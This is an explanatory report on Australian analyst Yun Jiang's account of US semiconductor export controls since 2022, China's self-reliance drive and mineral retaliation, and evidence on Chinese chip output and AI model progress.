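# Yun Jiang on US semiconductor export controls and China's response

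## What are the US chip controls, and what has Yun Jiang written about them?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. These restrictions are export controls, which are government rules that forbid selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a licence to do so. Yun Jiang is an Australian policy analyst who writes mainly about Australia's relations with China, and treats the chip restrictions as part of that subject. Jiang's fullest known discussion of them takes up about a page of a November 2023 report on whether Australia and China can have a stable relationship. It covers how the Chinese government understands the restrictions and why it responds by trying to make more at home. Jiang says very little there about how the rules work, so this section explains them first.

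### Chips, chipmaking tools and process generations

A chip is a sliver of silicon that can carry billions of tiny switches. Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of simple multiplications, and the AI chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD do many thousands of them at once. AI developers wire thousands of these chips together, so training speed depends on the speed of each chip, the links between chips, and the memory that supplies them with data. High-bandwidth memory supplies data faster by stacking memory chips in layers close to the processor.

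Armed forces want the same hardware to simulate weapons, find targets in images and steer uncrewed vehicles. *Semiconductors*, an overview by MERICS, a German institute that researches China, lists modern weapons, electric vehicles and solar panels as reasons chips are crucial to Beijing's plans.

The Wire China's *Semiconductor Shakeup* (2022) describes how the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, examined Chinese military purchase records from March to December 2020. Almost all the AI chips in them came from American companies, and CSET found no contract for a Chinese-made one. In each case the army bought through a Chinese intermediary. US controls at the time concentrated on military buyers, who are hard to identify when they buy through civilian intermediaries. The records cover less than a year, so they are better evidence of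 the army's dependence on American chips than of how many chips it had.

Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia and AMD own no factories for them and rely mostly on TSMC in Taiwan. The other leading manufacturers are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. These manufacturers all need machines that print, etch and inspect chips, which come mainly from US, Dutch and Japanese firms. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns. CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, which predates the October 2022 rules, described the United States and a few democratic allies as the sole producers of advanced chips and of many key inputs. That makes chips a chokepoint, meaning a product or technology that so few suppliers control that withholding it can stop a buyer's industry.

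Engineers rank chip factories by process generation, labelled in nanometres (7, 5, 3), with smaller numbers for more advanced processes. The number once roughly matched a physical dimension on the chip but is now closer to a brand name. A newer generation fits more switches into the same area and does more computation with the same electricity. A country two generations behind can still build working AI chips, but it needs more chips and more power to do the same job.

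### What the October 2022 rules restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced the rules on 7 October 2022. Part of the policy had been public since 1 September, when news came out that Nvidia and AMD could no longer freely sell their best AI chips to China. According to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, this caused weeks of confusion until the full policy appeared. A legal summary, *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), describes the measure as an interim final rule, which the government can put into force while it still collects comments. The rule has four main parts.

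The first covers AI chips. In the original version, a chip needed a licence if it reached both of two limits. One was 4,800 for the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was handling. The other was 600 gigabytes a second for the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence. Nvidia then legally offered Chinese customers the A800, essentially the same processor with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second.

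The second part of the controls covers chipmaking tools. American suppliers need a licence to equip a factory in China that makes processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips past comparable limits. The department's default is to refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories. It decides case by case for factories in China that belong to US or allied multinationals. *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries*, a note by the law firm Winston & Strawn, identified the handling of those cases as an open question.

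A third part of the controls applies to "US persons", a category that covers permanent residents as well as citizens. They need a licence to help a Chinese factory develop or make advanced chips. Fortune (2022) reported that this was the first time US export controls on China had applied to individuals as well as companies and organisations. It said the rule could affect hundreds of executives and professionals in China's chip industry, some of whom might have to choose between their job and their citizenship.

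The last part covers goods that no American company made. Under a foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over an item produced abroad if US software or equipment was used to make it. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American tools, so a Chinese firm cannot simply design its own powerful AI chip and have TSMC manufacture it.

### Military purpose, and the size of the lead

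The Commerce Department justified the controls by saying, in a press release that Winston & Strawn quote, that China was using such chips to produce advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning, and to commit human rights abuses. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* ties the rules to Military-Civil Fusion, a Chinese doctrine that calls for civilian technology companies to support the armed forces more closely. If that doctrine works as intended, a rule that tries to distinguish civilian buyers from military ones would achieve little, and the purchase records from 2020 suggest the same. This seems to be the best argument for restricting a whole country.

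But three weeks before the rules came out, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim. Schneider and Zhang (2022) quote him in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*. Sullivan said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", on which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced processors and memory. Under the new approach, any Chinese progress at the frontier counts as a loss, even if American chips are still better and whoever the customer is.

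Critics immediately noticed the gap between the two justifications. James Laurenceson, an Australian economist, collected several reactions in an article for the University of Technology Sydney (2022). Kevin Wolf, a former senior US export control official, said that the overwhelming number of applications were commercial. The American scholar Hal Brands wrote that Washington was trying to hinder "Chinese economic dynamism and military muscle alike". Jiang's 2023 report briefly gives both readings, the American one about a military edge and the Chinese one about constrained development, and does not choose between them. They are compatible, since a limit on computing power affects both missile laboratories and online retailers. Sullivan's wording makes the Chinese reading harder to dismiss as propaganda.

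### How the rules have changed

- **17 October 2023.** The department dropped the test of link speed and added one for computing power relative to the chip's size. This caught the A800 and a similar chip, the H800. It also extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, wherever the buying unit sits.
- **2 December 2024.** A further revision restricted high-bandwidth memory and lengthened the list of controlled tools, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* sets out. Caixin Global's *Four Things to Know About How the US Chip Controls Will Impact* (2024) counted 136 Chinese companies newly on the trade blacklist. According to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, two new rules also widened US authority over foreign-made chipmaking tools, one of them aimed at sixteen named entities that included factories connected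 with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.
- **April to August 2025.** The Trump administration first required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits. In July it said that it would grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 percent of the revenue.
- **December 2025 and January 2026.** President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent. The Commerce Department then moved chips of that class from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.
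- **June 2026.** The department issued guidance on the overseas units of Chinese companies, through which a Chinese owner could get the use of restricted chips without bringing them into China.

Controls on chipmaking tools became stricter in 2024, but policy on finished AI chips loosened from the middle of 2025. Allowing H200 sales is hard to reconcile with the goal of keeping the largest possible lead. Jiang's report came out a few weeks after the first of these revisions, and its discussion of American intentions covers only the Biden policy.

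### Jiang's career and publications

Jiang came to the subject from the Australian Government. According to her author profile at The Conversation, she was an analyst there from 2012 to 2019, with posts at the Treasury, the defence department and the department that serves the prime minister. She then researched geoeconomics, the use of economic means for strategic ends, at the Australian National University (ANU), and was a managing editor of its China Story blog. She also co-founded China Neican, a newsletter on Chinese affairs that began in November 2019; The China Story lists its issues under both her name and Adam Ni's.

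Later she became the first AIIA China Matters Fellow, a two-year post that the Australian Institute of International Affairs and the policy institute China Matters created to produce reports and commentary on China. She is now an adjunct fellow at the Australia-China Relations Institute of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS:ACRI) and researches competition policy at the Treasury.

Little of this output is about chips, and no known article by Jiang is devoted to the October 2022 rules. China Matters lists ten pieces by Jiang between June 2022 and October 2023, none with chips in its title. One, published in the *Sydney Morning Herald* a month after the rules, was about youth unemployment and the flight of wealth from China. Others dealt with Antarctica, birth rates, data security, and suspicion of Chinese-Australian scientists. The China Neican issues that The China Story reposted stop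 in December 2021, ten months before the rules. A search sometimes finds nothing closer than Laurenceson's article, since he directs UTS:ACRI, but the views in it are his.

Two shorter pieces from October 2023 bear on technology policy. *In the Australia-China relationship, Australia will always follow the US*, published in Pearls and Irritations, names technology among the fields where Australia need not follow the American lead, but does not mention the chip rules. *Securitisation challenges stabilisation in both China and Australia* draws on the same trip to China as the November report. Securitisation means treating more and more issues, such as trade or research, as matters of national security, and it is a common theme in most of Jiang's writing on economic policy.

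### The 2023 report and its interviews

Jiang's main argument in the November report, *Can Australia and China have a stable relationship?*, is also that the spread of security thinking in both countries is the biggest long-term obstacle to stable ties, because governments that think this way give up economic benefits and treat unknowns as threats. Jiang uses chips as an example, listing them with grain and eggs under self-reliance, Beijing's goal of producing critical goods and technologies at home so that foreign governments cannot cut them off. The passage, on the fifth of nine pages in the version China Matters (2023) published, does not mention the October 2022 rules by name or date.

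For the report, Jiang interviewed around a dozen international relations specialists in China in late August 2023. She acknowledges that the interviews do not cover every view in China and says they offer "a snapshot of mainstream thinking". She also cites Chinese journal articles and commentary. Five anonymous reviewers read the text.

A dozen interviews can show that an argument is circulating among Chinese scholars and how its parts fit together. They can also reveal views that a survey of Chinese journals would miss. Some of Jiang's interviewees admitted that China's own actions may have antagonised other countries, but said they would not feel comfortable publishing this.

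When Jiang writes that "most" scholars think something, she may be relying on seven or eight people. Even a random sample of twelve would have more than a 25% chance of missing an opinion that one specialist in ten holds, and Jiang does not describe how she chose her interviewees. They were foreign-policy scholars, so their views are good evidence of how their profession explains American motives, but much weaker evidence of whether a Chinese factory can do without Dutch machines or what China's leaders say in private.

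Six of the endnotes cite the Beijing interviews, for claims about Australia, respect and Chinese weakness. The passage on chips has only two notes, both citing news reports, one on Chinese subsidies and the other on Huawei's 2023 phone. Jiang's statement there that "Beijing believes" the United States is exploiting chokepoints is therefore best taken as her own reading of Chinese policy, though the interviews may well have informed it.

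## How does Jiang explain Beijing's response?

Jiang traces Beijing's response to a fear of being cut off. In the report for China Matters, she writes that the Chinese government believes Washington wants to contain China by restricting the flow of goods, technology, investment and information into industries crucial to its development. Beijing therefore sees any essential import as a danger, because the United States could block it in a war. Chips are a more pressing worry because Beijing thinks the United States is already restricting them in peacetime as a main way to contain China.

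Jiang says that until Xi Jinping took over in 2012, the conventional wisdom was that the Communist Party would stay in power as long as it delivered reasonable growth. Growth has since slowed, a more hostile world has left the leadership feeling cornered, and security now comes first. Self-reliance in chips is expensive, but a government that puts security first will pay for a domestic machine, even a worse one, where a government that cared mainly about growth would let a chip factory buy the best foreign one.

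Foreign trade then becomes a lower priority. Jiang expects the Chinese market to become harder for foreign companies in some industries, with less room for trade to grow in sectors Beijing wants to supply itself. She says this is not autarky (an attempt to live without trade), and notes that some Chinese experts doubt self-reliance is achievable given its cost to Chinese companies. She thinks foreigners are unlikely to talk Beijing out of the policy, though it might soften if the leadership decided that the focus on security was hurting growth and causing discontent at home.

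### Grain, eggs and chips

Jiang discusses food and technology together, and the food examples show the reasoning more clearly. Xi wants Chinese rice bowls filled with Chinese grain, so the government restricts converting grain land to fruit or fish farming, which might earn farmers more, and encourages converting forest to farmland.

Jiang's best example is a propaganda video on the Beijing subway. In it, an egg producer says that foreign companies tried to "choke" the business, so it developed its own breeding stock, and China's egg supply is now in Chinese hands. The fear is that a foreign supplier might stop selling to the producer, production would collapse, and the country would run short of eggs. This reasoning turns a commercial dependence into a question of national security, though no foreign government has done anything. Jiang argues that people who think this way can easily turn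 a dispute between two private companies into a security issue.

The egg producer fears what companies might do, but the US government has already cut Chinese companies off from chips more than once. Jiang does not dwell on this difference. The video is good evidence of how far security thinking has spread in China, but it doesn't show that such thinking is mistaken about chips.

### Two readings of the same rules

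According to Jiang, Washington argues that advanced chips have military and intelligence uses, so the controls protect its military edge. Beijing answers that the same chips have much wider uses, so the rules limit China's economic development.

Chinese officials have said much the same in public. The day after the October 2022 announcement, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the United States would not be able to stop China's development, as Jeong reported in *China Says US Semiconductor Export Controls Are "Self-Blockade and Self-Harm"*. In April 2024 Xi told President Biden that the controls were meant to "suppress China's trade and technology development". According to American Affairs, Xi treated them as a red line nearly as serious as US support for Taiwanese independence. Jiang therefore describes the official position correctly, whatever China's leaders say in private.

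Chinese scholars have since developed the argument. Filip Šebok, a China researcher based in Prague, summarises several of them in Institut Montaigne's *China's Industrial Policy Steamroller in Motion* (2025). Zhang Xin, of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, argued that Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 in 2025 partly because the military case for blocking them was weak, since foreign experts believe the Chinese army avoids foreign chips as too risky. This is hard to reconcile with the army's purchase records from 2020, in which almost all the AI chips were American, although the army may have changed its habits since.

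Two other scholars, Xiao Junpeng and Zhang Ting, compare the controls with American pressure on Japan's chip industry in the 1980s. They say American chipmakers lobbied for that campaign, while this time the government is leading and overriding companies that want to sell to China. They conclude that Washington wants to keep its technological hegemony. But the comparison also gives some support to the American reading, because a government that reduces its own companies' sales is not simply shielding them from competition.

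### Jiang's criticism of Beijing

Jiang takes Beijing's fear seriously but rejects its explanation for other countries' alarm about China. Most of the experts she interviewed doubted that China's own policies had affected how other countries see it. They dismissed the idea that its military build-up in the South China Sea and its authoritarian turn had caused alarm, and focused on how Washington uses these issues to rally allies.

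This seems to conflict with Chinese propaganda, which presents the country as strong. Jiang heard two explanations. One is that China is still too weak to challenge the United States and can only punish smaller countries. The other, closer to the official line, is that China is too polite to coerce anyone. In her article for Pearls and Irritations, Jiang traces both to a belief that China has no agency, or chooses not to use it. She thinks Beijing should give up its "victim mentality" and recognise that its actions can drive other countries away.

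Jiang does not apply this criticism to chips, but it fits the case that most shaped Chinese chip policy. Gregory Allen's 2023 CSIS paper, *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, describes the case of ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment. ZTE had illegally sold equipment containing American chip technology to Iran. It pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a $1.2 billion fine, then broke the terms of the settlement and made false statements to the US government. In April 2018 the United States barred it from buying American chips. ZTE soon faced bankruptcy, and survived because President Trump intervened at Xi's request.

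That November Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told an audience of China's leaders that the ban proved the need for independent core technologies. He drew a lesson about imports rather than ZTE's lawbreaking. This was reasonable, because even if ZTE deserved its punishment, the Chinese government could still be shocked at how quickly a foreign power had almost destroyed the company.

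### Self-reliance before 2022

Jiang writes that Beijing is "re-emphasising" self-reliance, which implies that the policy predates the October 2022 rules, but she does not say by how much. If China was going to build its own chip industry anyway, American controls explain less of what it has done.

China's policy of chip self-reliance predates the US export controls. China set up its national chip investment fund, the Big Fund, in 2014. The following year it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan with a technical roadmap for replacing imports in key industries. Caixin Global (2025) dates the turn to self-reliance to 1999 and its acceleration to 2018.

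Allen also treats 2018 as the decisive year. Three months after the ZTE ban, the science ministry's newspaper began describing 35 technologies in which China depended on foreign suppliers, seven of them directly related to chips. The state had supported the most profitable opportunities, but shifted its support towards removing chokepoints. In 2020 it exempted most Chinese chip companies from most import duties and profit taxes. A senior American official told CSIS that before October 2022, China's effort to remove US and allied technology was "already an eleven" on a scale of one to ten.

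Jiang's explanation, that Beijing feared being cut off, still holds if the fear is dated back to 2018. That fear explains the change of priorities that year well, but explains the 2014 fund less well, because Beijing at the time treated chips mainly as a matter of economic development.

Allen uses the same history to defend the controls. He argues that Beijing would seek independence whatever Washington did, so Washington had less to lose by trying to make the effort fail. This seems hasty, because Chinese companies were less committed to independence than their government. Their factories hesitated to buy Chinese machines because foreign ones worked better. One American chip executive told Allen that US actions were frightening enough to make Chinese firms avoid American suppliers without any order from Beijing. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied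 Chip Export Controls* also concludes that the controls accelerated a long-standing drive. The controls seem to have given companies their own reason to seek independence.

### The US$143 billion

Jiang says that Beijing "will spend" US$143 billion over five years on its chip industry. The figure probably comes from a Reuters story by Zhu (2022), *China readying $143 billion package for its chip firms*, which gives the same amount and period. Zhu cites three unnamed sources for a plan worth more than 1 trillion yuan, mainly in subsidies and tax credits. Most of the money would help Chinese factories buy Chinese chipmaking tools, with the state covering 20% of the cost. Two of the sources said the plan could start in early 2023.

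Three weeks later the plan was in doubt. Bloomberg reported that China was pausing large chip investments (Taipei Times, 2023). Some officials still wanted up to 1 trillion yuan, but others had lost faith in subsidies that had produced corruption and few breakthroughs, and many thought the money would be hard to find after the spending on COVID-19. Beijing was instead asking Chinese suppliers of chip materials to cut their prices. There is no public sign that the government later adopted the plan. Jiang's statement that China "will spend" the money, published ten months after the Bloomberg report, presents a disputed proposal as a commitment. The dispute also qualifies her claim that security comes before growth, since officials were still arguing about whether they could afford the plan.

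China did fund a third round of the Big Fund in May 2024. Fortune (2024) put it at 344 billion yuan, or $47.5 billion, about a third of the sum in Jiang's report. The earlier rounds were 138.7 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019, according to The Star's *China sets up third fund with US$47.5bil to boost semiconductor sector* (2024). The three rounds total about 687 billion yuan over a decade.

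The Big Fund also differs from the scheme Zhu described because it buys stakes in companies. In June 2026 it became the third-largest shareholder of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, as Cao reported in *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (2026). Chinese support also includes tax breaks, cheap loans and at least 15 local government funds. Total support over five years could therefore approach US$143 billion, but that differs from Jiang's claim.

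In December 2025, Chinese officials were considering another 200 to 500 billion yuan for chipmakers but had not settled the amounts or recipients, according to Financial Express' *China prepares $70 bn in chip sector incentives* (2025). People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026) reports that the electronics manufacturing plan for 2026 to 2030 gives top priority to "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits". Jiang correctly predicted that the state would keep funding the industry, though not through the particular package Jiang had expected.

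### Domestic AI chips and Nvidia

Beijing has also tried to increase demand for Chinese chips. In the Institut Montaigne collection, Mathieu Duchâtel describes a policy that began in Shanghai and then spread nationwide, requiring publicly funded computing projects to source 50% of their supplies in China. In November 2025 the government told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign components, while officials would judge projects further along case by case. These rules guarantee a market for Huawei and smaller chip designers such as Cambricon, which helps them much as a subsidy would.

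Beijing also put direct pressure on Nvidia. In July 2025, the month Washington agreed to license the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security flaws in that chip. In September the market regulator said Nvidia had violated China's antitrust law and announced a further investigation, and the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop testing another chip Nvidia had designed for China. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, made the same argument as the egg producer when he compared a company that relies on foreign components to a house built on someone else's foundation. By July 2026 Beijing was directly pressing AI companies to use more local chips, according to market sources quoted by Jay Liu in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (2026).

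Jiang anticipated this in general terms when she wrote that support for domestic industry would make the Chinese market harder for foreigners. Her remark about autarky has held up too. Qianer Liu reports in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* that the government has signalled it might let some companies buy a new Nvidia chip for high-end workstations because AI companies are short of computing power.

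Beijing is not behind every move away from Nvidia, however. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are redirecting part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, and Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026) says that Tencent may move up to half. ChinaTechNews.com's *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) attributes the shift to the US Commerce Department's decision in November 2026 to tighten limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia hardware in overseas data centres.

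### Retaliation through minerals

The largest gap in Jiang's account is China's use of its own chokepoints. China dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military electronics, and of rare earths, a group of metals needed for strong magnets. Allen put China's share of world rare-earth refining at more than 80%. Xi set out the strategy in April 2020, when he called for making foreign production chains more dependent on China so that it could deter others by threatening to cut off supplies.

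China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, the month of Jiang's interviews. She mentions critical minerals only once in her report, as a possible difficulty in trade with Australia. In December 2024, a day after Washington extended its chip controls, Beijing banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also banned all exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military applications) to American military users. It imposed controls on certain rare earths in April 2025 and a much wider set of controls in October.

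These measures gave Beijing something to bargain with. In July 2025 Washington lifted a ban on selling chip design software to China, and China agreed to speed up rare-earth shipments. After Trump and Xi met that October, each side postponed its newest controls. China has extended its suspension of the wider rare-earth rules until 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), China has also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January, but still bans sales to military users.

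In fairness to Jiang, Allen wrote in 2023 that Beijing seemed to think restricting rare earths would do China more harm than good. But the omission also follows from her focus on China's attempt to escape dependence on other countries. Many of her interviewees also thought China could do little to hurt the United States.

Jiang did anticipate how Chinese experts would justify China's October 2025 controls. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar whose argument appears in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, presents them as a response to an American rule, issued ten days earlier, that extended US restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms. In this account, China is still only reacting, as it was in Jiang's interviews. But the sense of weakness in those interviews has faded. Jin Canrong, a political scientist at Renmin University, argued in November 2025 that Beijing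 was now ready to fight back, partly because it had realised that it had leverage of its own, such as rare earths.

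## Have the controls held China back?

Jiang says little about whether the controls work. In the report for China Matters, she points to the Mate 60 Pro, a phone that Huawei released in August 2023 with 7-nanometre (nm) chips from a Chinese factory. She puts the factory two generations behind the world's leading chipmakers in 2023. She doesn't draw a conclusion about the controls from this gap or from the Chinese experts' doubts about the cost of self-reliance.

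Whether the controls have held China back depends on what they are supposed to limit. The results differ a lot between the best chip China can make, the number of chips it can make, the quality of its AI models, and the progress of its armed forces.

### What the Mate 60 Pro showed

Huawei launched the phone while the US commerce secretary was visiting China, and Chinese state media declared that American pressure had failed. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* calls the chip a legitimate breakthrough. SMIC made it after the Trump administration had tried to stop the company from getting below 10 nm and the Biden administration had tried to push Chinese factories back above 14 nm.

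SMIC did this without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced printing tools, which China cannot buy. It used older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print with light at a wavelength of 193 nm, compared with 13.5 nm for EUV. One DUV exposure can print lines about 40 nm wide, but the finest layers of a 7 nm chip need lines about half that width. The factory therefore splits a pattern into two or more coarser ones and prints them in turn on the same layer, slightly offset. TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips without EUV by 2018. But each extra pass takes up time on an expensive machine, so the factory finishes fewer wafers (the silicon discs from which it cuts chips), and an error of a few nanometres between passes can ruin the chips.

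Jiang's two-generation gap follows from the node labels. TSMC was making 3 nm chips in 2023, two steps beyond 7 nm (7 to 5, then 5 to 3).

The phone is a poor test of the October 2022 rules in particular. According to CSIS, SMIC was selling simpler 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022, and had been developing the phone chip's process since early 2020. It could also buy most of the equipment legally. Under restrictions on SMIC from December 2020, the Commerce Department presumed it would refuse licences only for items "uniquely required" for 10 nm and below, although factories can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment from one generation of chips to the next. Over about six months, the department approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers.

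A phone chip is also weak evidence of how many AI chips a factory can make, because AI chips are much larger. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, gives an example in which 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. An AI chip of 800 square millimetres works only if an area equal to 5.84 phone chips is free of defects. The chance of that is 0.7 to the power of 5.84, or about 12%. Fewer large chips also fit on a wafer, so the same wafer produces about 30 times as many working phone chips as working AI chips.

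Huawei seems to have designed its newer chip with smaller pieces of silicon to reduce this problem. Its 2025 flagship AI chip, the Ascend 910C, joined two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, while the newer Ascend 950 joins two of about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, the share of good pieces would rise from 18% to 35%.

### The best chip China can make

The process gap has grown since Jiang wrote. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), testimony to Congress by a former official who worked on the controls, puts China two generations behind in 2019 and three in 2025. The process names fit this estimate. In 2019 SMIC was at 14 nm and TSMC was at 7 nm. By the end of 2025 TSMC had reached 2 nm, while China, according to McGuire, still could not make anything better than 7 nm at scale. McGuire adds that the process at which China had plenty of capacity was five generations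 behind.

The label slightly understates SMIC's progress, since the company has kept improving its 7 nm process. The latest version fits 113 million transistors (the switches on a chip) into a square millimetre. Epoch AI compares this with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. It expects TSMC's density to stay about double SMIC's until 2030, because China is unlikely to have its own advanced printing machines before then.

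The gap is wider for AI chips. The strongest version of the Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend on paper. McGuire expected Huawei's best chip to fall from 20% of the computing power of Nvidia's best in 2025 to 4% by the end of 2027, and Epoch AI's more recent projection for 2027 implies about 6%.

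Huawei compensates by connecting more chips, and plans a single system of 8,192. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with Nvidia in this area, though Huawei hasn't published figures showing how well distant chips in such a system communicate.

### How many chips it can make

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's chip output from how much memory Huawei can obtain, then converts that output into the number of H100s that would do the same arithmetic.

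| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei therefore produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. Even this output depends heavily on foreign parts. About 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese factories can supply, and the rest need foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or that smugglers brought in. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

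Jiang wrote that sanctions left Huawei unable to get advanced chips made in other countries. That was too strong even in 2023, since Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone contained memory chips from the South Korean company SK Hynix. In 2024 Huawei also obtained roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company, according to Epoch AI. Some chips that appear to be made in China were therefore made abroad and obtained because enforcement failed.

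Satellite images give a partly independent check. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei has 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They estimated how much power the buildings could supply to computers from the cooling equipment on the roofs, and which chips were inside from Huawei's sales. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

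A comparison of two sites can't give a national total, especially because many Chinese companies use Nvidia chips elsewhere. But China does not seem short of buildings or electricity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in China and 56 in the United States, a much smaller gap than the one in chips.

The shortage also makes Chinese plans look ambitious. The AI company DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of the stronger Ascend 950s in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half the number of those chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The cluster would provide about as much computing power as Horinger has now.

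### How good its AI models are

Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones than these numbers would suggest. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, while the best American models are closed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI, using its own index of many benchmarks, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

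These figures may make the open models look better than they are. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Even ten months is much shorter than the chip gap of three to four years.

This is partly because Chinese developers do not depend only on Chinese chips. They have Nvidia chips that they bought legally or stockpiled, and they rent others in data centres abroad. Smuggling adds an unknown number. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses this computing power unless sellers have to check who their customers are.

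Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, also lets a developer benefit from computing power that someone else paid for. In autumn 2026 US security agencies accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. The commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, notes that Chinese releases then went quiet for two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences, which many people took as confirmation. Moonshot said that the gains in its earlier K3 model came mainly from its own design, and K3.1 Pro improved on K3 despite the new defences. This counts against the claim that Chinese progress comes entirely from distillation, but distillation may still have contributed a lot, since Moonshot could have collected the answers before Anthropic strengthened its defences.

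Chinese chips do best at inference, which means running a finished model for users. DeepSeek handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (word fragments), and the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds. This was much easier because DeepSeek could reuse stored results for 97.2% of the input, according to Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026).

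Training a model is harder. Epoch AI says DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia when Huawei's own engineers couldn't complete a training run. Huawei has made progress since. In April 2026 it said its chips had been used for part of the training of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, Baptista reported for Reuters. Tom's Hardware describes a Huawei-led team that used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs for post-training, the later refinement stage. But the South China Morning Post still described leading Chinese models as reliant on American chips for training.

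### Whether the controls slow military use

There seems to be no public measurement of how much the controls have held back China's military, although that was the official reason for them. CSIS expected SMIC's 7 nm chips to reach the Chinese military "inevitably", but did not estimate how many would or what difference they would make.

The shortage of AI chips is weak evidence that the controls have held back China's army. A weapons laboratory needs far fewer chips than a company serving millions of users, and Beijing could give it priority. The controls could therefore do serious harm to Chinese AI companies while barely affecting the army. They might still affect it if future military systems need very large models, or if a weaker AI industry has less to offer the army.

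Secrecy makes the question harder to answer. The technology analyst Paul Triolo, writing in late 2024 in American Affairs' *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*, says that China largely stopped revealing new supercomputers after the United States restricted the parts for them in 2015. In May 2024 China's chip industry association warned insiders against giving technical information to the media and outside consultants. Triolo expects continued pressure to make AI developers secretive too.

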